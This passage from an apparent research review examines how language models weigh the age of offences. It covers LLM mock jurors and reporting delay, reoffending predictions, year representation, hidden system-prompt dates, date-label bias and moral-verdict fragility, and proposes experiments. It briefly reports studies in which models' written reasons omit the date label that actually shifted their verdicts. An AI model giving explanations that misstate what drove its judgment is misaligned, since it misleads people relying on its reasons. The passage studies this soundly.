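| o1-preview | 87 (34%) | 69 (27%) | 54 (21%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 (1%) | 0 | 1 (under 1%) |
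| All three | 193 (25%) | 161 (21%) | 133 (17%) |

The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.60 times as high at 5 years as at 35 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.05). The manuscript's phrase "1.60 times more likely" overstates this a little. Guilty verdicts fell from 25 per cent at 5 years to 17 per cent at 35, so a guilty verdict was about 1.45 times as likely at 5 years.

The probability ratings changed less. Delay accounted for about 2 per cent of their variation (η² = .02), whereas the number of accusers accounted for 35 per cent. In one regression, the average rating fell by about 1.4 points with each step up in delay, or roughly 3 points between 5 and 35 years. A change of that size in a blame rating would be within the 5-point margin used in the earlier example of an equivalence test for differences too small to matter.

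As the delay grew, o1's ratings fell most and Claude's fell least. Sun and colleagues had expected o1 to show the fewest biases because it was the best at reasoning. That prediction makes sense only if a juror should ignore the delay, which is doubtful. Memories fade and witnesses die, so a juror may be reasoning well in being slightly less sure of a 35-year-old allegation. But a juror may also doubt it because of the myth that a genuine victim would have gone to the police at once. The size of the fall can't show which reason explains a model's lower ratings.

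Claude returned 4 guilty verdicts in 768 runs and GPT-4o returned 273, although their average ratings were almost the same, at 62.3 and 61.8. A 62 per cent chance of guilt is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Claude's ratings were rarely far from 62, with a standard deviation of 2.7 compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues ran Claude at a temperature of 0.5 and the OpenAI models at 1.0, which may have contributed to the difference. A model that almost never convicts at 5 years can't convict much less often at 35. Blame ratings that stay at the top of their scale have the same problem, except that here the verdicts stay at "not guilty".

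### Whether the effect levels off

The difference between 20 and 35 years was not statistically significant, but the counts don't show the effect of delay levelling off after 20 years. Guilty verdicts fell by 32 between 5 and 20 years and by 28 between 20 and 35 years, and these falls are equal in log odds, the scale the regression uses. The difference between 5 and 20 years also narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.052). There were enough runs to establish the full decline from 5 to 35 years, but not either half alone.

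The results don't establish a steady decline either. A logarithmic curve through the first and last totals would predict about 151 guilty verdicts at 20 years, and chance could easily explain the difference from the 161 the models returned. Three dates are too few to test the plateau formula, and there are no data for the first five years, when a curve that falls early would drop most.

All 24 versions also describe the same trial, so the confidence interval does not account for how the results might differ in another case, such as one with a medical report or an eyewitness.

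### Errors in the printed statistics

Several figures in the accepted manuscript are wrong, and some of them concern the delay:

- For 20 against 35 years, the manuscript gives a p value of .700. The Wald statistic beside it (the coefficient divided by its standard error, then squared) is 3.29, which corresponds to a p value of about .07. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.98 to 1.63, fits .07 as well.
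- The analysis of variance gives identical results for race and for delay: F = 20.00 for the main effect and F = 4.09 for the interaction with the model.
- The Wald statistic for the defendant's social status is 367.77, but its coefficient and standard error imply about 4.8.

The first error matters because a p value of .700 would suggest no change after 20 years, whereas .07 is weak evidence of a further fall.

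The duplicated F values almost certainly belong to delay, and the correct ones for race are missing. Both are printed with 2,295 degrees of freedom, which is the number of responses (2,304) minus the number of groups compared. Three delays and three models make nine groups, which gives 2,295. Two races and three models make six groups, which would give 2,298.

The reconstructed counts reproduce the printed odds ratios for delay, their standard errors and the overall conviction rate of 21 per cent, so the main finding about verdicts does not depend on the faulty numbers. The abstract of the version published in *Law and Human Behavior*, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025), gives the same main results as the manuscript but none of the statistics in question, so it neither repeats nor corrects the errors.

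### Two transcripts side by side

Sun and colleagues also gave the models two transcripts at once, identical except for one detail, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. When that detail was the reporting delay, GPT-4o and o1 picked the defendant in the transcript with the shorter delay every time.

The manuscript describes GPT-4o as showing no bias over delay and o1 as showing a strong one, but prints "p = 1.000", with a confidence interval from .858 to 1.000, for both. A p value doesn't have a confidence interval, so this p must be the proportion of pairs in which the model chose the shorter delay. The standard method also gives this interval for 24 choices out of 24, and the design contains exactly 24 such pairs, because there are three ways to pair the delays and eight combinations of the other details.

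Claude mostly refused to choose, so there is little evidence of how it compares the delays.

When o1 read one transcript at a time, shortening the delay from 35 years to 5 changed its conviction rate by 13 percentage points. When it saw both transcripts together, it made the same choice every time. A forced choice turns even a slight leaning into a unanimous result, so it shows which way a model leans but very little about how strongly.

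Side-by-side choices do help show whether an effect persists when a model compares cases directly. The race effect seems not to persist. GPT-4o and o1 gave White defendants higher guilt ratings when they read the cases separately, but Sun and colleagues found no racial bias in their side-by-side choices. The effect of delay did persist, which suggests that both models treat a long delay as a legitimate reason for doubt.

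### The explanation from memory

One of the nine preliminary questions was how strong the accuser's memory of the incident was likely to be. Of the nine answers, this one correlated most strongly with delay (−0.19). Runs with a higher memory rating tended to have a higher guilt rating (a correlation of 0.41). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, supported the explanation that a longer delay lowers the model's estimate of the accuser's memory, which in turn lowers its confidence in the defendant's guilt.

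There are two reasons to be cautious about the link through memory. First, the models answered the memory question before they rated guilt, so the question may have drawn their attention to fading memories. Before Sun and colleagues added these questions, they ran a pilot in which GPT-4o and Claude also gave more guilty verdicts when the delay was shorter. The effect of delay therefore doesn't depend on the questions, although the link through memory might. Second, mediation analysis relies on correlations. On some runs a model may favor the accuser's account more, and therefore rate both her memory and the defendant's guilt higher.

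The models' views about trauma complicate the account. They also rated whether traumatic events make memory weaker (1) or stronger (7). Guilt fell by about 0.6 points with each step in delay where the trauma rating was lowest, and by 2.4 where it was about 4.5. This is the reverse of the expected relation, because a juror who thinks trauma strengthens memory ought to worry less about a long delay.

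Sun and colleagues suggest that the models apply a simple rule that memory fades, without using their own answers about how trauma affects memory. Differences between the models could also explain the result. The analysis pooled all three, so if o1 gave higher trauma ratings than Claude, its stronger response to delay would produce this pattern even if beliefs about trauma influenced neither model. The average trauma rating was also only 2.6, so the models mostly answered that trauma weakens memory. The analysis therefore had little evidence of how a model behaves when it firmly gives the opposite answer.

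A similar problem affects the question of whether reporting an assault has become easier. A juror who thinks it was once much harder might excuse a long silence. The models agreed strongly that it is easier now, averaging 6.2 out of 7. Their answers had no detectable effect on how they treated delay, but nearly all were close to 6, which is too little variation for an analysis to detect any influence.

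### Human jurors and the same transcripts

The human jurors in Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo's study convicted more often when the defendant was White and when he had several accusers. In *For some of Peter Nygard’s victims, justice was delayed but not denied*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, the researchers say that the reporting delay did not influence the jurors' ratings. Sun and colleagues present this as a difference between people and models.

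The evidence that people and models differ is weak. With 752 people and three delays, about 250 people read the case at each delay. Their guilt ratings varied far more than the models' did, with standard deviations between 22 and 32 points. The margin of error on the difference between two delays is therefore about 5 points either way, and a fall of 3 points, like the one in the models' ratings, would usually have gone undetected. About half the human jurors convicted, so the margin of error for verdicts is about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the 8-point fall in the models' conviction rate. People may respond to delay as much as these models do. A small effect was easier to detect in the models because their answers varied less and there were three times as many of them.

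Other experiments on people have found effects of delay, but not always in the same direction. In *Factors Affecting Juror Decisions in Historic Child Sexual Abuse Cases* (2010), Pozzulo, Dempsey and Crescini gave 295 mock jurors a case in which the accuser came forward 2, 15 or 30 years after the abuse ended. Guilt ratings were higher at the shorter delay. In *The Effect of Delayed Reporting on Mock-Juror Decision-Making* (2022), by Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo, jurors convicted more often after 25 years than after 15. The researchers suggest the relation may be curved.

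One explanation Sun and colleagues offer is that the #MeToo movement made people more aware of why victims stay silent. If so, people might see a very long delay as a sign of how hard it was to speak. A researcher who tested only delays of 5 and 35 years could miss this kind of curve, because the results at both ends could be similar despite a dip in the middle.

### Why this is not a discount for age

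If a model juror lowers its guilt rating from 65 to 62, it is rating the defendant as slightly less likely to have done it, and is not necessarily being more lenient towards a guilty person. Delayed reporting changes the evidence as well as the time elapsed, a confound that the expenses story avoids by having Daniel confess the same day.

Two of the preliminary questions come closer to measuring blame and trust. One asked how ashamed the model felt of the accused person's behaviour, and the other asked to what extent he would commit sexual assault in a wide variety of situations. Both ratings were slightly lower at longer delays, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.06. These small declines may reflect the same doubt about whether he committed the assault, since someone who doubts it has less reason to be ashamed of him or to expect another assault.

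*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* uses a more informative verdict. Its simulated jurors choose the most serious charge of which the defendant is guilty, from a list that separates intentional, reckless and negligent crimes, and a human expert rates the severity of each charge on a scale up to 15. The verdict therefore gives evidence about blame as well as guilt. But a juror might choose a lesser charge because they doubt the facts, and a long delay would still increase that doubt.

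A researcher could deal with this by rewriting the trial so that the accuser goes to the police on the night of the assault. They record her statement and take a DNA sample, but because of a laboratory backlog, nobody matches the sample until 5, 20 or 35 years later. The statement and sample then date from the night of the assault in every version, so guilt ratings should barely change. The researcher could then tell the model that the jury has convicted the defendant and ask how much blame he deserves. If the blame rating fell as the delay grew, doubt about his guilt would be a poor explanation.

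Sun and colleagues' result still gives a reason to expect a model's "blame" rating to fall in the companion version of the expenses story, in which Daniel denies the fraud, even if the model doesn't discount old offences. The drop of 3 points is only a rough guide to the size of that fall, since a dispute over receipts depends far less on memory.

### Predicting reoffending from a record without dates

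No published experiment seems to have varied the years since a conviction and asked a language model to decide on hiring, parole or forgiveness. But researchers have asked models to predict reoffending from people's criminal records, which is relevant to trust.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) used records of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, in 2002 and 2003. They first asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, whether each person would reoffend, and it predicted that none would. They then showed it two people at a time and asked which was more likely to be arrested again within four years. They presented each pair in both orders and scored each person's risk as the share of comparisons in which the model picked that person.

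The scores closely tracked the criminal record. Their correlation was 0.91 with having a previous felony conviction, 0.28 with age, and −0.02, or almost none, with whether police actually arrested the person again.

That last figure may make GPT-4o mini look worse than it is. Lowe and colleagues compared people only within groups that a statistical model had already rated about equally risky, which left out the easy comparisons. Nothing else in the records predicted rearrest well either. Age was the best predictor, with older people less likely to be rearrested.

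More importantly for a discount curve, the prompt left out when convictions happened. In the example that Lowe and colleagues print, one of the two people is a 60-year-old woman who was convicted of a felony "in the past", which could mean two years ago or forty. The Philadelphia research shows that a conviction is a much stronger warning in the first few years than it is later, and Lowe and colleagues cite it to explain why a model might rely on a person's history. But GPT-4o mini couldn't apply that finding without knowing the conviction's date. Its heavy reliance on past convictions therefore isn't evidence that it would ignore their age if it knew it.

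Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The prompt gave each defendant's age, current charge, and number of previous convictions and juvenile charges, again without dates. About 48 per cent of the defendants were arrested again within two years. All three models predicted a higher rate of reoffending than that. The rates predicted by human volunteers and by COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, were close to the true rate. The models were no more accurate than the volunteers.

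*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study with invented case histories, also found that models gave offenders higher risk scores than human experts did. Together with the prediction that nobody in Washington would reoffend, these results suggest that the overall level of suspicion depends heavily on the model and on how the researcher asks.

Newer models with fuller information have done better. *Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) had seven models judge the risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings. GPT-5 outperformed a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. A parole hearing normally covers when the crime took place and what the prisoner has done since, so GPT-5 probably had the information that the Washington and Florida prompts lacked. It is unknown whether GPT-5 used the dates,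 and asking it would not resolve this, because the reasons it gave did not reliably explain its predictions. A researcher would have to change the date of the crime in the transcript and see whether the prediction changed.

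## How models respond to dates and durations

A story can date an offence with "ten years ago" or "in 2016". With "in 2016", a model can work out how long ago the offence happened only if it has the right current year. Researchers have studied how models handle years, current dates and date labels, but nearly always with questions unrelated to wrongdoing. Their results suggest what shape a discount curve might take and show several ways a measured curve could be misleading.

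### How far apart two years are

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, from 0 to 1, for every pair of years between 1525 and 2524. They then looked for a formula that predicted the ratings. One candidate, the reference-log-linear distance, starts from how far each year lies from a reference year *R*, which they set at 2025. For years *i* and *j* it is

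> |ln|R − i| − ln|R − j|| if both years fall on the same side of R
>
> ln|R − i| + ln|R − j| if they fall on opposite sides

The years 2020 and 2015 are 5 and 10 years before 2025, so the distance between them is ln 10 − ln 5, or 0.69. The years 1925 and 1920 are also five years apart, but they are 100 and 105 years before 2025, so the distance between them is 0.05. Under the formula, the recent pair is therefore about 14 times as far apart as the old one.

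The formula breaks down very close to the present. 2024 and 2026 are each one year from 2025, and ln 1 is zero, so the formula gives a distance of zero between them, as if they were the same year. It therefore can't be used to predict what happens in the first year after an offence.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the reference formula explained 58 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 49 per cent for a logarithmic formula that treats years as ordinary numbers. When the prompt called the same figures numbers instead of years, the logarithmic formula did better, explaining 71 per cent compared with 49 per cent for the reference formula. This is good evidence that the model handles years differently from other numbers. The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-4o is weaker. The reference formula was the best fit for its ratings of years, explaining 54 per cent of the variation, but it explained 65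 per cent for plain numbers, which have no present to be measured from.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models compress years logarithmically as they recede from a point near the present. This pattern describes several of the larger models well, but the reference formula gave the best fit for only six of the 12 models, and Gemini-2.0-flash was among the exceptions.

Li and colleagues estimated each model's reference point by finding the run of neighbouring years that the model rated least alike. The estimates were 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2011 for Gemini-2.0-flash and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. They warn that other properties of the years affect these estimates, so 2010 is probably not the year that Llama would treat as the present. A year might also stand out from its neighbours because the training text contains a lot about it.

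Evidence from inside the models supports this. Li and colleagues examined neurons in selected layers of ten models whose workings are open to inspection. About 1 to 2 per cent of these neurons responded much more strongly to a figure presented as a year than to the same figure presented as a number. In the larger models, the average activity of the most selective of these neurons was lowest at a particular year and rose on either side, roughly with the logarithm of the distance from that year. Li and colleagues also trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal state. In several models, the early layers mostly held the numerical size of the years, and distance from 2025 became easier to estimate in deeper layers. A probe can show that a model contains this information, but not that the information affects its answers.

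### If blame followed the same distance

Nobody has tested whether a model's blame ratings follow this internal distance. If they did, blame would roughly follow the logarithmic curve, falling by the same number of points each time the offence's age doubled. Its age doubles five times between one year and 32, and three of those doublings happen by year eight. Three fifths of the fall would therefore come by year eight and only one fifth in the last sixteen years, when the slow decline would be easy to mistake for a plateau.

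This inference is weak because a model can register that an offence is old and still give its age no weight. An early fall in distrust would also have another possible explanation, because the risk of reoffending falls fastest in the early years too.

Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference*, came closer to measuring how long ago something seems. They gave each model a short timeline and a current time (1905, for example) and had it rate how close an event was to that time, from 0 to 1. They replaced names and events with placeholders so that the model could not rely on remembered history. In all four models, ratings peaked at the stated present and fell gradually for events up to fifty years earlier. Beyond fifty years, Qwen3-30B rated almost everything near zero, while Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini sometimes rated very distant events as close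 to the present.

The prompt asked how "close" the event was but labelled the ends of the scale "dissimilar" and "similar", so the ratings may mix nearness in time with likeness. Even so, the results are mildly reassuring for the expenses story, whose longest interval is 32 years, but less so for the medieval landlord story. If a model gave odd ratings to offences from 300 and 500 years ago, it might be because it handles such long periods erratically.

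### What year the model takes it to be

A model learns from text that ends at some date, its training cutoff, and people use it for months or years afterwards. Unless the prompt gives the current date, the model has to estimate it from its training.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. The direct way was to ask for the current year. The indirect way was to have the model continue a phrase such as "In 1960 there". If the likeliest next word is "was", the model is treating 1960 as past, and the first year for which "is" or "will" becomes likelier than "was" gives the present implied by its grammar. In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data.

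Suppose that a model assumes it is 2024 and someone consults it in 2026. It will read "in 2016" as eight years ago instead of ten. If discounting is steepest at the start, the same two-year error does more damage to recent offences:

| Year of the offence | True age in 2026 | Age if the model assumes 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 32 years | 30 years |
| 2016 | 10 years | 8 years |
| 2022 | 4 years | 2 years |
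| 2025 | 1 year | Still in the future |

A curve built from calendar years could therefore be wrong mainly in the part where most of the discounting might happen.

Stating the date is only a partial remedy. Van Adrichem and colleagues added the line "The current year is …" to the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, and tried 351 different years from 1900 to 2250. When asked the year, a small model they had trained with such a line gave the stated one in 94.6 per cent of cases. Its verb tenses implied the stated year in only 1.7 per cent of cases, and the year they implied was always between 2019 and 2030.

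Results varied among larger models. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the stated year when asked, and its verb tenses matched that year 53 per cent of the time. For Gemma3-27B the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Most of the 351 years were decades or centuries away, so this was a much harder test than changing a model's date from 2024 to 2026.

Because the two measures differ, asking a model what year it is, or how long ago 2016 was, may not be enough to check an experiment. The model may answer correctly even if something else in it still treats 2024 as the present. It is unknown whether a blame rating would depend on the stated year or the year implied by grammar.

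### "In 2016" or "ten years ago"

Relative wording also causes errors, at least on factual questions. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 questions that ended in a year, such as "in 2019", and replaced the ending with a relative one, such as "5 years ago". They counted back from the year each model gave as the current one, and checked that the model could do the subtraction. The six models still failed on 28 to 50 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly with the calendar year.

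With relative wording such as "5 years ago", Llama 3.1 8B lost half of its correct answers. It lost 48 per cent when the researchers deleted the date altogether, so the relative wording helped little or not at all. GPT-4 lost 30 per cent with the relative wording and 47 per cent with no date. These figures come from old models, and they exaggerate the net loss because they leave out any question that a model answered correctly only with the relative wording.

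*Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of the same problem, suggests this is because "2 years ago" in training text is informative only to a reader who knows when the document was written, and the training of these models did not explicitly account for that. The models may have learned to pay little attention to such phrases.

The difficulty may not carry over to Daniel's story. A model asked who won a prize five years ago has to convert the phrase into a year and then recall who won that year. It needs only the interval to judge Daniel, and "ten years ago" gives that directly. Relative wording is therefore the better choice for the main experiment, with calendar wording used in a side test.

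That side test can cross both wordings with a stated current date. In this example, the prompt gives the date as either 1 June 2022 or 1 June 2026, and the cells show how old the offence is:

| Date in the story | Today is 1 June 2022 | Today is 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "On 1 June 2021" | 1 year | 5 years |
| "On 1 June 2017" | 5 years | 9 years |
| "One year ago today" | 1 year | 1 year |
| "Five years ago today" | 5 years | 5 years |

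Four of the cells describe an offence committed five years earlier. If the model responds only to elapsed time, all four should get the same rating. The two relative rows show whether the model discounts between one year and five. If it does discount, but "On 1 June 2021" gets the same rating under both stated dates, the model is ignoring the stated date. If the rating for "Five years ago today" changes with the stated date, the model is responding to the calendar year itself, perhaps because it associates different standards with 2017 and 2021.

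Daniel's ages could spoil this test because the vignette normally says he is 42 and was 37 when he made the claim, which reveals the five-year gap without any dates. The story should give only one age here, or none.

### The date nobody typed

Many models receive a current date that neither the user nor the researcher supplied, because the software that formats a conversation for the model often inserts it into the hidden instructions. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured this date's effect on six open models, using four standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and programming. They removed randomness from the answers, so repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly.

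Changing the date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6 per cent of answers between right and wrong. Moving it by one day switched 4.3 per cent. Average accuracy hardly changed, because the switches in each direction largely cancelled out. When a model judged other models' answers, its verdicts also changed with the date.

Few of these questions could have depended on the date, so most of the changes presumably came from giving the model a slightly different prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) supports this reading. Across nine models and six datasets, rewording the system prompt in six ways made accuracy vary as much as changing the hidden date did. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more sensitive to the date.

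A discounting experiment that runs over several days therefore sends slightly different prompts each day. If the researcher tests the recent offences on Monday and the old ones on Thursday, the difference between the two sets of results includes the effect of the date. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing, recording and reporting the date. None of the 11 evaluation packages they examined fixes the date by default, and none of 16 published papers that used such models reported it.

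In the crossed test, the researcher also has to change the hidden date to match the stated one. Otherwise the prompt may give the current date as June 2022 in one place and December 2026 in another. A version that rewords the date line without changing the date ("The date is …" instead of "Today is …") would show how much the wording alone affects ratings.

Keeping the stated dates fairly recent is also safer. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates in any year and found some that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by up to 36.5 percentage points. They traced the losses in the two Llama models mostly to refusals. These were extreme cases, and ordinary old dates such as the first days of 1970 and 2000 did no more harm than recent ones. But a researcher who makes an offence older by moving "today" into the distant future should count refusals at each date.

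### Changing only the date on a text

A different group of experiments attaches a date label to a text and leaves the text unchanged.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages by how well they answered a search query. The researchers then gave each passage an invented publication date, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, in one-year steps. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date in the top ten moved 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places. Larger models generally changed their rankings less than smaller ones from the same developer.

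The design makes the effect look more certain than it is. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made them newer on average, and a preference for old passages could not have shown up. A companion test has the same weakness. Four models chose between two equally relevant passages, and Fang and colleagues then labelled the chosen one 1980 and the other 2025. Between 9 and 25 per cent of the choices reversed, but some might have reversed with any added text. Giving every passage the same date would have shown how many choices reversed for that reason.

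Swapping the labels avoids this problem. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories. In the prompt, they labelled one text as written "recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". The models picked the better text, then judged the same pair with the labels swapped.

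GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72 per cent of the time when that explanation had the new label and 42 per cent when it had the old one, a shift of 30 percentage points. Its shift for stories was 16 points. Gemini shifted by 16 points for explanations and 4 for stories. The flip rate must be at least as high as these shifts, and could be higher because verdicts that moved towards the old label would cancel out verdicts that moved towards the new one.

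*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used the same materials with six judges. Its figures for GPT-4o are identical to the earlier study's, so they should not count as a second confirmation. The table gives the shifts for stories and how often the models' written reasons mentioned the date label.

| Judge | Shift towards the "new" story (points) | Reasons mentioning the date: stories (%) | Reasons mentioning the date: explanations (%) |
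|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The models did not respond to every label in this way. Switching the author's label between "male" and "female" moved verdicts by no more than 6 points in either direction, and no model consistently favoured one gender.

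### What the stated reasons leave out

Claude-3-Haiku's choices between stories depended heavily on the date label, but the label never appeared in the reasons it gave. In the 2025 experiments, no dates appeared in either model's reasons. Labels giving the authors' ethnicity, by contrast, appeared in 46 per cent of Qwen3-235B's reasons for choosing an explanation, but swapping those labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points.

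The answer format may partly explain why models did not mention the date more often. The prompt asked for a verdict and then a brief reason, so the reason could not influence the verdict. A model that reasons at length before answering might mention the date more often. But mentioning the date did not remove its effect. Gemma-3-27B mentioned it in nearly half of its reasons for choosing an explanation and still shifted by 37 points.

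A model might lower Daniel's blame rating by 20 points between versions but mention only the amount he took in its explanation. As with GPT-5's parole predictions, the explanation therefore can't replace a comparison of the versions.

### Why a reaction to dates isn't forgiveness

The labels in these experiments give dates for pieces of writing, not for misconduct, and the older item does worse. An old explanation may be out of date, which is a sensible reason to prefer a newer one, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to an old fraud.

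A model could still appear lenient because it gives less weight to old information in general. If it treats anything from fifteen years ago as less relevant, its blame rating for Daniel's fraud will fall, but so will its praise rating for a good deed of the same age. A researcher could test this with a matching story in which Daniel finds £600 in a taxi and hands it in. If praise for the good deed fades as fast as blame for the fraud, the model is probably discounting all old information. If only blame fades, leniency towards old wrongs is a better explanation.

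None of the date-label experiments can show the shape of a discount curve. The judges compared only 1950 with 2025, and Fang and colleagues leave the effect of gap size to future work.

Models can also favour newer rules, which can work against people who offended long ago. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests whether models choose the version of a law that governs a dispute. Models scored over 70 per cent when the newer version applied and below 25 per cent when the older one did, often because they applied the newer provisions anyway. Simple hints about which law applied improved the results substantially. A model with this habit might judge old conduct by rules that did not exist at the time, and so allow too little for changed standards. The signed handbook in the expenses story largely guards against this.

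### How long an interval seems

Intervals of the same length can feel different to people. An idle evening, for example, seems longer than a busy one to the person living through it. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, turned five such illusions into 6,684 pairs of short stories about events of equal length. In one pair, Emily spends the evening doing household jobs in one story and watching a ceiling fan from the floor in the other. The question is either which event felt longer to the character or which felt longer to read.

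Sixty people answered questions from a set of 250 hand-edited pairs. They showed the expected illusion in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and viewpoint. The 14 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaned the same way as people in all seven. The models chose the story that psychologists would predict more often than people did, by an average of 17 percentage points across all ten combinations. For empty and busy intervals seen from the character's viewpoint, people chose the empty one 70 per cent of the time and the models chose it 84 per cent of the time.

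This does not necessarily mean that the models represent time as more stretched. As with the paired trial transcripts, a forced choice can make a slight but consistent preference look strong. Bao and Srikumar also suggest that models may give the typical answer where individual people's answers vary.

Obvious cue words don't explain most of the results. When Bao and Srikumar removed words that named or evaluated the difference between the stories, three of the five illusions barely changed. But the preference for the empty interval fell towards chance when the question was about the character's experience.

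The finding covers minutes and evenings, which are much shorter than fifteen years, but it affects how to describe Daniel's later life. A story that gives him three jobs, a divorce and a move abroad might make the fifteen years seem longer or shorter than one in which he stays in the same job. It would also suggest that he had changed more. The safest course is to describe the intervening years in the same few words at every date, and to avoid words such as "long" or "only" for the interval.

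## Wording, point of view and order of details

Moving Daniel's offence from last year to twenty years ago changes the text of the story, and a change in text alone can shift a model's judgment. Before attributing a drop in blame to elapsed time, a researcher has to know how much blame varies across different tellings of the same story.

### How often verdicts change when the facts do not

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. Four other models, all now old, then made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that the post gave too little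 information.

A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The table shows flip rates for three kinds of rewriting, next to the share of original posts on which the three runs did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Three runs disagreed (%) | Surface edits (%) | Added remarks (%) | Point of view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
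| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 |

Each surface edit deleted a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added a remark about something like the weather. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the resulting 7.5 per cent flip rate as noise because it falls within the rate at which the models disagree with themselves, 4 to 13 per cent.

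That comparison is too generous to the models, because three runs are more likely to disagree with one another than one new run is to differ from the usual verdict. If a model gives an unusual verdict on a small share of runs, *p*, three runs disagree about 3*p* of the time, but a single new run differs only about *p* of the time. For a post that splits the model evenly between two verdicts, the figures are 75 and 50 per cent. A fair noise floor would therefore be between a third and two thirds of the 8.3 per cent in the table, or roughly 3 to 6 per cent. The mismatch is visible in DeepSeek's figures, which implausibly make it look more consistent when posts are edited than when they are left alone. The surface edits probably had a small effect beyond this noise.

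Verdicts flipped most often on posts where the model's answers already varied between runs. Verdicts that the other party was at fault were the most stable, flipping 8.9 per cent of the time. Daniel's case is closer to the posts where the model found the narrator at fault. About 9 per cent of those verdicts flipped after surface edits, and about as many after added remarks, but 42.3 per cent flipped after a change in point of view.

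### What the change in point of view involved

Third-person rewrites, which called the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3 per cent of verdicts. First-person rewrites flipped 21.3 per cent, even though the original posts were already in the first person.

Those rewrites removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The labels in the prompt also changed, from the forum's own, such as "You're the Asshole", to plainer ones, such as "At_Fault". About a fifth of verdicts therefore flipped without any change of grammatical person. The extra 6 percentage points for third-person rewrites better estimate the effect of third-person narration alone, but only roughly, because Gemini rewrote the whole text each time.

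Both kinds of rewrite moved verdicts away from blaming one side and towards blaming everyone or no one. Daniel's story has no second party to share the blame, so the effect could be smaller there.

Telling Daniel's story in the first person ("I claimed £600 …") also changes its content. A man who brings up his own fraud from twenty years ago seems to feel guilty about it, and the model is now talking to him directly. A version told by his employer would help separate these effects, because it is also in the first person but contains no confession to the model.

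### Admitting to a pattern

In one of the added remarks, the narrator admitted to a habit, for example by saying "This isn't the first time I've done something like this." The remark flipped 12.1 per cent of verdicts and tended to increase blame for the narrator. This result is somewhat relevant to clean time, because such an admission is the opposite of a clean record.

Some of these flips may have been reasonable, since a habit is a fair reason to judge someone more harshly. But a remark saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted flipped almost as many verdicts (11.6 per cent), so the models may have been reacting to self-criticism in general rather than to the narrator's record. The instructions also required Gemini to remove any claim that the behaviour was out of character, so some rewrites removed a defence as well as adding an admission.

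In Daniel's story, someone else can supply the record of his later conduct. The researcher can compare "Employers have checked all his claims since and found nothing wrong" with "A later employer caught him doing it again", and with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If the irrelevant sentence changes the model's trust in Daniel as much as the clean record does, the model isn't responding to the time he has gone without misconduct.

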